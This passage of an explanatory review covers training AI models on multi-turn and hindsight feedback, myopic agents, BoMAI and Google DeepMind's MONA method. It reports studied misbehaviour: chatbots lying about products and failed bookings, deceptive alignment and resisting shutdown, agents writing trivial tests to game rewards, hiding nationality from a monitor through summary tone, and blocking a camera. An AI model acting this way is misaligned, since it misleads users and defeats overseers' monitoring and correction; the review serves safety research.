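|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU similarity to the target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
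| Programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to hard math problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per math conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

The reported average improvement of 18.5 percent is relative to the better baseline. In mathematics, the 4-point gain amounts to about eight more correct answers in 200. Engagement rose by 46 percent, but this is weaker evidence because the training rewarded engagement directly. The most informative comparison was on the document task, where a reward with the same three terms but no simulated turns did worse. The gains therefore seem to come partly from the later turns, not just from the additional terms.

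In a study with 201 people, who each wrote a document over at least eight turns, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time spent by 10.4 percent compared with the untrained model. Participants took longer with a model that was only told to ask questions than with either of the others, and one complained that it kept asking the same questions. CollabLLM also asks too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53 percent of ambiguous cases, up from 16 percent, but it answered clear questions directly only 72 percent of the time, down from 90 percent.

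*MIMESIS* (2026) first trains a user simulator and then rewards an agent for complete conversations with it. But the agent can learn only the behavior it needs to succeed with that simulated user. *UserProxyBench* (2026) compared seven simulated users and found that the same agent asked 0.26 fewer questions per successful conversation when the user revealed too much. The agent earned the same reward, so training would reinforce asking fewer questions, though the study did not train an agent to confirm this.

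### Rating after the consequences are visible

Longer conversations don't help if the rater still believes something false at the end. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore show the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the chatbot can see the features of the three available products. With ordinary feedback, the shopper rates the chatbot right after the conversation. With hindsight feedback, the shopper decides what to buy, learns whether the product has the feature, and then rates the chatbot.

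The shopper's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the needed feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In training, a language model played both the shopper and the rater. With ordinary feedback, a Llama 2 chatbot reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. At least 71 percent of its shoppers must therefore have bought a product without the feature they needed. In one case, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. With hindsight feedback, the average rating was only 0.41, but the average utility rose to 0.18.

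Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a Llama 3 chatbot on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost equal, so a test that stopped there would have missed the difference.

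The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, because the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making false claims about the product. When the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, utility still reached 0.12. But the simulation does have to extend far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove that if rewards vary by at most 1 per step, showing N steps of consequences leaves an error of at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ) when comparing two policies. For γ = 0.9, this is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The bound shrinks because discounting gives distant harms little weight, so it offers little protection against a serious harm that appears very late. Liang and colleagues also caution that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

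### When a conversation changes the judge

A model that earns reward from later turns can also gain by changing the person who will judge them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with decision problems in which the AI's actions can change a person's preferences. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one earns −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. An agent that maximizes Bob's ratings will therefore convert him if it plans for more than two steps, but not if it counts only the next rating.

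They prove a general version for problems in which one action permanently changes a person's preferences. If the person's average rating can be higher after the change than before, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile. But a short horizon isn't always safer. Misleading headlines get clicks immediately and lose the reader's trust later, so only an agent with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid them.

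Asking for a judgment at the end doesn't solve Bob's problem, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion. The RLHS experiments keep the shopper's need fixed, so they test protection against false beliefs but not against changed preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find faults in all of them. The most cautious one accepts a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

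But manipulation doesn't require a long horizon. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 on thumbs ratings from simulated users in conversations of only one or two turns. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted support for them. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. Even when only 2 percent of the users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognize them and behaved well with the rest. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change.

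Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to subtler attempts to talk the user out of booking. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to 10 steps and found no clear increase in harm, but training was too unstable to settle whether longer horizons are worse. All the users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the users' reactions were unrealistic.

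### Which harms a longer horizon would remove

Ratings from real users suggest that a later judgment would catch some harms and miss others. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed over 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over value judgments or personal decisions received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the signs used to identify such actions often included expressions of regret.

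In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues used a preference model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among up to 32 replies. On 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, this did not much change how often the replies were harmfully deferential. Broader preference training therefore seems to avoid some of the bias in raw user ratings, but it did not correct the deference.

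A short horizon causes the harm when the same person would rate the reply differently after seeing what followed. Examples are the unasked question about the speech, the television without 8K resolution and the booking that was never made. Approval itself is the problem when the person would still approve later, as with a false belief that nobody corrects or a preference that the conversation has changed. A longer horizon doesn't remove these harms, and in Bob's case it creates the incentive for them. Rewarding long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI proposed to measure, could discourage a model from urging impulsive actions that users come to regret, but it might not discourage the model from confirming unfounded suspicions if users never learn the truth.

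## Why a short-sighted agent might be safer

An agent that counts only Bob's next rating never turns him into a conspiracy theorist, because converting him means losing 100 now for gains that come only later. Several of the behaviors that AI safety researchers fear most also involve an immediate loss for a later gain, so an agent that ignored the future would have no reason for them.

### The argument and its premises

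The main example is a model deceiving the people who train and oversee it. In *Deceptive Alignment*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues describe a model that learns that training will modify it if it scores poorly. If such a model has goals of its own, it can behave well during training to keep them, then pursue them afterwards.

Gathering money or computing power also takes effort now and pays later, and so does resisting shutdown. Suppose overseers will switch an agent off after the present step. It can do its task and earn 1, or it can spend the step disabling the switch, earn nothing now and then earn 1 in every later step. The later rewards are worth

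γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

which is more than 1 if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. An agent with γ = 0.9 would give up as much as 9 now to disable the switch, and an agent with γ = 0.99 as much as 99. With γ = 0 it would give up nothing. Elliott Thornley proved a related result in 2024. According to the research summary *Corrigibility Failure*, he showed that more patient agents will pay higher costs to manipulate a shutdown button.

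The argument for short-sightedness has four premises:

1. No harmful action pays off within the current step, and most cost something.
2. Any benefit to the agent comes in later steps.
3. The agent gives no weight to later steps.
4. The agent takes a costly action only if its objective gives it a reason to.

It follows that the agent won't pay to deceive its overseers, gather resources or resist shutdown.

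The first premise is the most likely to fail, because it has to hold for every harmful action the agent could find. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that an agent rewarded for approval would gain immediately from altering its overseer's brain chemistry. More ordinary manipulation can also work quickly, as it did for the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained in conversations of one or two turns.

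Short-sightedness gives the agent no reason to avoid harm that doesn't lower its immediate reward. If two plans both score 5 today and one of them would poison a river next year, the agent is indifferent between them.

The fourth premise depends on what the agent wants. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. Not pressing it represents deception. If γ is the discount between episodes, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ, so a reward-maximizing agent presses whenever γ is below 0.1. But an agent could have the short-sighted goal of not pressing the button. It would then act like the deceptive agent without considering the next episode. Any sequence of actions is consistent with some short-sighted goal, so short-sightedness alone never guarantees safety, though the post describes such goals as unlikely to matter in practice.

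### What counts as short-sighted

The agent in this argument ignores everything after the current step. Under a weaker definition, a short-sighted agent can plan freely within an episode but ignores what happens afterwards. Abram Demski's forum post *Partial Agency* describes a broader idea, an agent that optimizes through some channels of influence and not others. For example, a good forecaster changes its beliefs to fit the world but doesn't try to make its predictions come true. Demski also counts respect for an off button as partial agency.

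An agent can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a program forecasts a shop's sales every morning, earns a reward each day for accuracy and starts a new episode every Monday. It has two ways to cheat:

- **Spoil Monday's forecast.** The program deliberately forecasts too little on Monday and loses some reward. The manager then orders less stock, the shelves are empty for the rest of the week, and sales are easy to predict.
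- **Make a forecast come true.** The program issues such a gloomy forecast that the manager closes the shop at noon, which makes the forecast accurate the same day.

| What the program ignores | Spoils Monday's forecast | Makes a gloomy forecast come true |
|---|---|---|
| Everything after today | No | Yes |
| Everything after this week | Yes | Yes |
| Its own influence on sales | No | No |

All three programs are short-sighted in some sense, but only the last is honest in both cases.

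Short-sighted training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo also stresses. If a supervisor immediately rates each forecast by how much it will help accuracy over the whole week, the program has to account for the whole week to earn a high rating. It may learn to spoil Monday's forecast if doing so makes the week's forecasts more accurate overall.

Demski suggests that ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict given answers, discourages such long-range tricks by default. Suppose one part of a neural network worsens today's answer in a way that makes tomorrow's question easier. Training penalizes that part today. Tomorrow it rewards whichever parts give the easy answer, including parts that did nothing to make it easy. The penalized part may therefore gain too little to survive training. Reinforcement learning differs because it explicitly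 credits earlier actions for later rewards. Demski presents this argument as a rough intuition and leaves open whether anyone can make it precise.

### Imitation and approval

The simplest design for a short-sighted agent imitates a person one step at a time. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that such an agent would never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later. For example, it would not give a person an overly simple plan just to make that person easier to copy.

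An imitator is safe only if the person it copies is safe and the copy is accurate. An agent that sees people buy paperclips might conclude that people want as many paperclips as possible and act on that, and short-sightedness does not prevent such mistakes.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, proposed an agent directed by approval instead. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the overseer is a human called Hugh. The agent estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. This standard is more demanding than the quick thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

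If Hugh sees where options B and C lead, he might rate A at 5, B at 12 and C at 0. The agent then takes B because it has the highest rating. The agent has no goal that C would serve, and it gains nothing from misleading Hugh tomorrow. But if Hugh overlooks what follows B, he might rate it at 3, and the agent would take A. As Arbital notes, an agent whose actions get the highest ratings is not necessarily optimal.

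The agent's estimate of Hugh's rating can also be wrong. On a related Arbital page, Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. A model that predicts human judgments might learn the general rule that people approve of whatever maximizes some quantity. In an unfamiliar situation, that rule might lead it to a disastrous action that no one would approve of.

### Short-sightedness as a property to check for

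Evan Hubinger, who also led the work on *Deceptive Alignment*, treats short-sightedness as a possible safeguard in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (posted as evhub, 2019). Good behavior in training can't show that a model is honest, because a deceptive model would behave well too. Hubinger therefore looks for a property that developers can easily train for and verify, and that makes any capable model that has it safe. He wants to define the property by how the model works internally, so that developers can check for it by inspecting the model instead of testing every possible input. Short-sightedness is a candidate because a truly short-sighted model gains nothing from deceiving now to benefit later.

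The short-sightedness Hubinger wants goes beyond a discount factor of zero. In the discussion of a later post, *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), he describes an agent whose objective concerns only its own action, not the action's consequences. Such an agent might aim to produce the action closest to what a trusted person would do.

Suppose the trusted person is an engineer designing a bridge. An agent imitating the engineer may have to calculate how the steel will corrode over a century, because the engineer would. But it chooses each line of the design because the engineer would choose it, not because the bridge will stand. If lying to an inspector would get a better bridge built, an agent that cares about the bridge has a reason to lie, while the imitator lies only if the engineer would.

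One engineer's abilities limit what this agent can do, so Hubinger uses a theoretical construct called HCH as an example. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of many copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. HCH would be far too inefficient to run directly, but a model could try to predict its answer.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a safety result for BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that plans ahead within an episode but ignores rewards from later episodes. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards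 are zero.

The agent can plan as far ahead as the end of an episode, but it maximizes only that episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until all the episode's rewards are final, so power outside the room can't help it get more reward.

BoMAI starts with a huge set of possible models of the world, updates their probabilities as it learns, and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead. This is more likely when the agent expects to learn more from the mentor, so it happens less often over time. If the set includes a true model of the world, and a similar set of possible mentor policies includes the mentor's actual one, any shortfall in the agent's reward per episode relative to the mentor's shrinks to zero.

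Safety requires more than this, because the agent might misunderstand where its reward comes from. It could model the reward as the number the operator types or as the number stored in the computer's memory. Both models fit the agent's experience equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But an agent that believes the reward is the stored number might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes it.

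Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalizing memory. If a model needs ℓ memory cells to predict what happens during an episode, they multiply its initial probability by a factor proportional to

βˡ

where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, ten extra cells make a model ten billion times less probable at the start. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. An agent that believes the outside world is frozen has no reason to influence it.

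The safety theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate model in which the current episode's rewards depend on the agent's influence on the outside world needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually stops using such models approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

The evidence for the assumption is weak because it doesn't directly concern models of the whole world. Cohen and colleagues found that, among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

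The theorem also doesn't establish how long the agent takes to become safe or how small β must be. Cohen writes in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, that he suspects the agent is safe for its whole lifetime but has proved this only in the limit. No real computer could run the algorithm, which has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, but Cohen and colleagues hope that practical systems can borrow the design.

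Even in the limit, the agent may do harm inside the room. It earns reward for convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this manageable, because operators can discover a faulty answer and use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a new proposal. They are more concerned that the agent could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. But the operator then gives up any useful answer from that episode, and this defense works only if the operator recognizes the danger.

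### Objections about usefulness

Ngo's first objection is that a short-sighted agent needs a far-sighted overseer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer only has to recognize a good outcome, and the agent works out which actions led to it. A simple program can recognize a won game of Go. Rating every move immediately would require understanding Go at least as well as the finished AlphaGo does, and Ngo estimates that this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. Similarly, it is easier to judge a speech after seeing the audience's reaction than from a draft.

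Defenders reply that the overseer can be stronger than the agent, for example because a person has several AI assistants. The overseer could also wait until the end of a task and then rate every action. This restores the missing information but brings back some of the danger, because if the agent's first ten actions mislead the overseer about the result, all ten may get high ratings.

Yudkowsky makes a broader objection in the discussion of Hubinger's 2021 post. He argues that if people want an AI system to design a complicated nanoscale machine that has to work over hours or days, some part of the process must reason about distant consequences. Another commenter, johnswentworth, restates this as the claim that a short-sighted solver can't solve a far-sighted problem.

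Hubinger agrees that the problem is far-sighted but rejects the rest of the argument. His agent can use prediction, search and deduction to reason about the distant future, as in the bridge example, and is short-sighted only in what it aims at. This answers the claim that short-sighted agents must be incompetent, but leaves open the practical question of what they should imitate. Hubinger concedes that imitating HCH is probably not powerful enough for the most ambitious tasks, and suggests stronger objectives, such as finding the hypothesis that best combines HCH's initial judgment with the fit to the data.

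An agent that ignores later payoffs in a simpler way does lose plans like B. Some useful work, such as looking for bugs in a program, doesn't need such plans. For other work, developers who accept far-sighted agents will have better products. Demski writes that he used to expect "immense pressure toward full agency" to defeat attempts to keep agents partial. He has become less sure, because partial agency seems common in nature and fits the way learning works. But if a company loses its customers because its agents can't carry out long plans, the loss of usefulness becomes a safety problem too, since the safety of those agents won't protect anyone from a competitor's agents.

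### Objections about safety

Ngo also argues that the overseer's foresight can bring back the danger. *Non-myopia stories* credits him with the point that an objective can be short-sighted in form but far-sighted in effect. Suppose an overseer gives each action a in state s an immediate rating M(s, a). The same ratings are the optimal values for a far-sighted agent with the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (highest rating available in the next state)

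This formula is Bellman's equation rearranged. If the overseer rates A at 5, B at 12, and the best action after B at 9, the formula with γ = 1 gives rewards of 5 for A and 12 − 9 = 3 for B, which are the original rewards. A short-sighted agent trained on the ratings therefore has the same best policy as a far-sighted agent trained on the rewards, and the same kind of planning helps both.

The main defense of short-sighted training is that real overseers make less dangerous mistakes when they use it. The equivalence doesn't rule this out, because it concerns perfect learners and a fixed set of ratings. In option C, an automatic reward of 20 for passing the tests also reinforces the earlier step that gave access to the test files. With immediate ratings, the overseer has to approve that earlier step separately. An overseer who sees no good reason for it can give it a low rating without knowing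 what the agent would do next.

Ngo replies that this works only if the overseer doesn't rate actions by their predicted outcomes. An overseer who expects the tests to pass, and mistakes passing tests for success, will rate the first step of C at 22. But an overseer who ignores outcomes can't teach the agent plans like B.

*Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Ngo about an agent that plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. Suppose the agent writes one paragraph at a time, and the overseer has to judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller. To judge this well, the overseer predicts the later paragraphs, reads the predicted propaganda and is persuaded by it. The overseer then rates the first paragraph more highly, which reinforces the plan to manipulate. An overseer who never sees the propaganda can't be persuaded by it but is worse at judging the novel.

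Ngo concludes that predictions detailed enough to train a competitive agent will usually be detailed enough to transmit the manipulation. He acknowledges that manipulation might depend on finer details than useful work does, but thinks this unlikely because useful work such as designing a rocket also depends on fine details. His conclusion seems too pessimistic for tasks where a rough idea of the plan is enough to judge it. For example, an overseer can tell that a coding agent has no need to open the test files, even if the overseer can't predict the exact code the agent would write. The MONA experiments begin to test whether such judgments are good enough in practice.

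Ngo concedes that short-sighted training makes a difference if an agent can tamper with its own reward. A far-sighted agent learns to seek out states where tampering is possible, while a short-sighted one learns to tamper only when it is already in such a state. He gives this little weight because he expects basic precautions to make it very unlikely that an agent discovers tampering by accident. That expectation looks less secure now that evaluators such as METR have to check agents' runs for exploits of the scoring.

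The commenter dxu raises a different safety objection to Hubinger's design, arguing that if the process an agent imitates would deceive people, an accurate imitation will deceive them too. An imitation too rough to copy the deception will probably also fail to copy the useful planning, since both come from reasoning about consequences. Hubinger answers that developers should choose a process that would not deceive anyone. That answer is consistent, but it means short-sightedness can only keep the agent from adding deceptive aims of its own, and cannot make an unsafe process safe to imitate.

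Finally, a short-sighted agent may build a far-sighted one. Suppose the quickest way to finish today's task is to start a program that will plan for years. An agent that ignores what happens after today has no reason to avoid this, or to switch the program off afterwards. Hubinger acknowledges the problem but considers it solvable, and cites a decision theory called LCDT as a proof of concept. If an agent can write and run software, developers would have to check the programs it starts as well as the agent itself.

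## Training short-sighted agents with far-sighted approval

An agent that compares only immediate rewards rejects option C, whose final score of 20 is false, but it also rejects option B, the best plan. MONA, a training method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, can make B attractive to the agent without making C attractive too. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how promising it looks, and gets no credit for later rewards. The team tested MONA in three small environments where ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to cheat.

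### What a step earns

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to pick the action with the largest value of

immediate reward + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

MONA trains it to pick the action with the largest value of

immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later, made without seeing what the agent does afterwards. The training program needs only a small change. It still collects complete runs, but then cuts them into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and treats each step as its own episode.

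Suppose the overseer sees that B leads to 9 more, and sees nothing useful for later in the first steps of A and C. With γ = 1, those first steps earn:

| First step of | Immediate reward | Later reward | Approval | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 20 (false) | 0 | 22 | 2 |

Ordinary training reinforces the first step of C most strongly. With MONA, the tidying that makes the test files accessible earns only 2. However, an agent that already had access to the files could still earn the 20 by rewriting them.

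Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step only if it needs at least two of its steps, none of which would be enough alone. They argue in a forum post that single-step hacks are less dangerous because one action offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation, and because developers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage.

The MONA paper also proves a theorem about incentives, using a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if arrows lead from its action through that variable to a reward that counts in its objective. In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, and through it every later state and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. With MONA, only the current reward and approval count, so the agent has no incentive to control anything after the current step.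 It still has an incentive to control the approval, so it can gain by making a bad action look good.

How well a MONA agent can perform depends on the approval. If the approval equals the optimal value of the next state, MONA's objective is the one in Bellman's equation, and the agent acts optimally. If it equals the value of that state under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, an expert who tosses a coin after B averages 7.5. An agent trained on that expert's values takes B and then, because the reward is immediate, the action worth 9, for a total of 12.

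Both results measure success by the reward the designers wrote down, so an overseer whose approval includes the false 20 makes the agent choose C. MONA protects against C only if the overseer disagrees with the written reward where it is wrong.

### Writing the tests before the code

The first environment represents work that people can't fully check, so that they rely on the agent to help measure its own success. The agent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. It receives a programming problem in plain English and takes two steps:

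1. It writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. Another copy of the model scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem.
2. It writes a program. The reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, with a small penalty for long programs.

The agent should write varied tests and then a program that solves the problem. It can hack the reward by writing correct but trivial tests that a useless program can pass. To detect this, Farquhar and colleagues ran the programs on high-quality tests that were not used in training. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

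Ten agents were trained with each method. Although both methods used the same rewards for each step, ordinary training led to higher measured rewards than MONA but produced programs that did badly on the separate tests. The MONA agents did better on those tests.

The hack became obvious after about 500 training steps. When asked to sort a list of numbers, an agent with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, with the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as the input. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agents mostly repeated one test and wrote a program that always returned the same value.

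The difference comes from how each method assigns credit. The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose that varied tests score 0.9 for correctness and the program passes 70 percent of them, while trivial tests score 1 and the program passes them all. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 for varied tests and 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.10 for trivial ones. MONA credits it with only the weighted test score, which is 0.09 for varied tests and 0.10 for trivial ones.

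MONA therefore gives the agent almost no reason to prefer one kind of test over the other, and the slight difference in this example favors the trivial ones. The MONA agents' varied tests probably came from the original model's existing behavior. The experiment is good evidence that MONA doesn't teach this hack, but weaker evidence about whether approval can teach good behavior.

Ordinary training doesn't always teach the hack. In early versions of this environment, the original model rarely tried any hack, and both methods produced well-behaved agents. In the final version, agents tried the hack under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

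### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

The second environment tests whether an agent learns to hide its reasons from a monitor. The same model summarizes a made-up loan application, then accepts or rejects it after reading only its own summary. The model should ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary.

Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that an agent that ignores nationality gets less reward. Whether income exceeds expenses predicts the rewarded decision 70 percent of the time, while nationality predicts it every time. The agent receives 1 for a rewarded decision and −1 for any other. An agent that relies on income and expenses can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that uses nationality can average 1.

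| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for decisions | Well above 0.4, nearly perfect | About 0.4 |
| Monitor penalty, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Effect of changing only the nationality | Large drop in reward | Almost none |

The agents with ordinary training hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described these figures as a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the teacher was Welsh, but as "very little disposable income" when the teacher was English and everything else was the same. The second step then rejected the English applicant. The agents also made summaries negative by stressing information that no application contained, such as a credit history.

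This agent had no private scratchpad to plan the deception in, and the monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused it. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still hid it. They suspect the original model already tended to avoid the subject, perhaps because of its safety training, and that this made a hidden signal easier to learn than an open one. If so, developers can't prevent hidden reasoning just by keeping the monitor's verdict out of the training reward.

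To check that the hack took two steps, the team gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let it make the decisions. Early in ordinary training, the copy received nearly as much reward as the agent, so the agent was mainly exploiting how the original model already reacted to tone. Later, the agent did much better than the copy because it had learned to put signals in the summary and to read them when making the decision. MONA never credits the summary with the reward for the decision, so it doesn't reward this kind of coordination between steps.

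### Blocking the camera

The first two environments have only two steps. The third is a four-by-four grid, with runs of up to 50 steps. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box pushed into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The hack is to block the camera with a box, then push both boxes into the hole. The intended behavior earns 0.95 if it takes 5 steps, while the hack earns 1.85 if it takes 15.

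To calculate approval, Farquhar and colleagues first found the best policy under a corrected reward, which subtracts 1 for every box after the first. A move's approval is the value of the resulting position under that policy, so it comes from an overseer who knows exactly what the agent should do.

They trained ten neural-network agents with each method, using PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the results that the team released:

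| Training | Intended behavior | Hack | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

To test whether MONA works only by keeping agents from discovering the hack, the team started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. That agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as one that started from scratch. MONA therefore also changes which behavior training reinforces.

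The grid also allows the team to vary how far ahead the agent optimizes. For a horizon of M steps, the agent maximizes roughly

the next M rewards + approval of the position reached after them

With accurate approval, a horizon of one step was enough to solve the task. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but if the horizon was too long, it learned to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without the hack. Longer horizons remained safe when blocking the camera required two or three boxes. Outside an experiment, though, developers don't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

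Without approval, the agent could solve the task only with a longer horizon, but it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval. The agent's safety here comes from the short horizon, and most of its competence from the approval.

A longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher return. In one example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. This happens, for instance, if one path pays 1, −10 and 100 and the other pays 0, 9 and −100. The first path has the higher total after one step and after all three, but not after two. An agent can also complete the early part of a long hack by accident, if that part pays well within its horizon, and the rest may then come within its horizon too. A short horizon therefore makes long hacks less likely but doesn't rule them out.

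The team also built an auction environment, which gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each valued the item more highly in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning for a penny. The agents tried this for a while, signaling, for example, by opening with a bid of 0.0001 when they valued the item highly and 0.01 when they didn't. But they always went back to ordinary bidding, as they did with MONA, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

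### Why the overseer must not use the outcome

An overseer who waits to see how an action turns out can reintroduce the later reward as approval. If the overseer runs C to the end, sees a score of 20 and approves the first step by that amount, the step earns 2 + 20 = 22, the same as in ordinary training.

Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loan applications. A frozen copy of the model, which training did not change, read each summary and decided on the application, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer benefit from cooperating with its own second step, so it learned to write summaries whose tone signaled the decision to the frozen copy. Nationality again determined the decisions.

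They arrange the possible sources of approval roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves of steps that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful a step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes this judgment.
4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward.
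5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

They expect that approval will work best in many cases when it is based on the overseer's own prediction of how useful a step will be, and they used this kind of approval in the main experiments with language models. Requiring that the overseer be able to finish the task personally is a stricter standard, since people can often judge a plan that they couldn't have made.

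An accurate prediction can be as harmful as an observed outcome. Suppose traders in a prediction market bet on the reward each loan summary will lead to. Some may notice that the tone reveals the nationality, and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer then approves of the summary without knowing why the price is high. Ngo's objection to short-sighted training, that an overseer who predicts outcomes well passes the hack on to the agent, applies fully to such a market. It applies less to an overseer who approves only of benefits they can explain, because they would discover the reason for the high reward.

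This restriction excludes PRMs trained on rollouts, because their scores already depend on outcomes. That dependence does little harm if a program can check answers reliably, but if the check has a flaw, rollouts that exploit it count as successes, and the PRM learns to give high scores to the steps that prepare for the exploit. Training on human labels for each step avoids this problem.

The restriction also conflicts with training on hindsight, in which Liang and colleagues showed raters a simulated outcome, which made a shopping chatbot more honest. Farquhar and colleagues think judging in advance is safer for very capable systems, and would use other methods against hacks within a single step. In the shopping experiment, the shopper learned whether the television really had the needed feature, so hindsight corrected a false belief. In the loan experiment, the reward favored discrimination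 that the designers didn't want, so using that reward as approval taught the agent to discriminate. Hindsight therefore helps when the outcome is a better guide than the overseer's first impression, but does harm when the agent can exploit the measured outcome.

The overseer can take some results into account. In the discussion of the forum post, one of the researchers recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This prevents many simple mistakes while revealing only one step of the future.

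### Hacks within a step and plans nobody understands

MONA gives no protection against hacks that fit into one step, such as flattery in a single reply. In the test-writing environment, some agents wrote programs that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer from a list. The penalty for long programs, rather than MONA, made this hack unrewarding.

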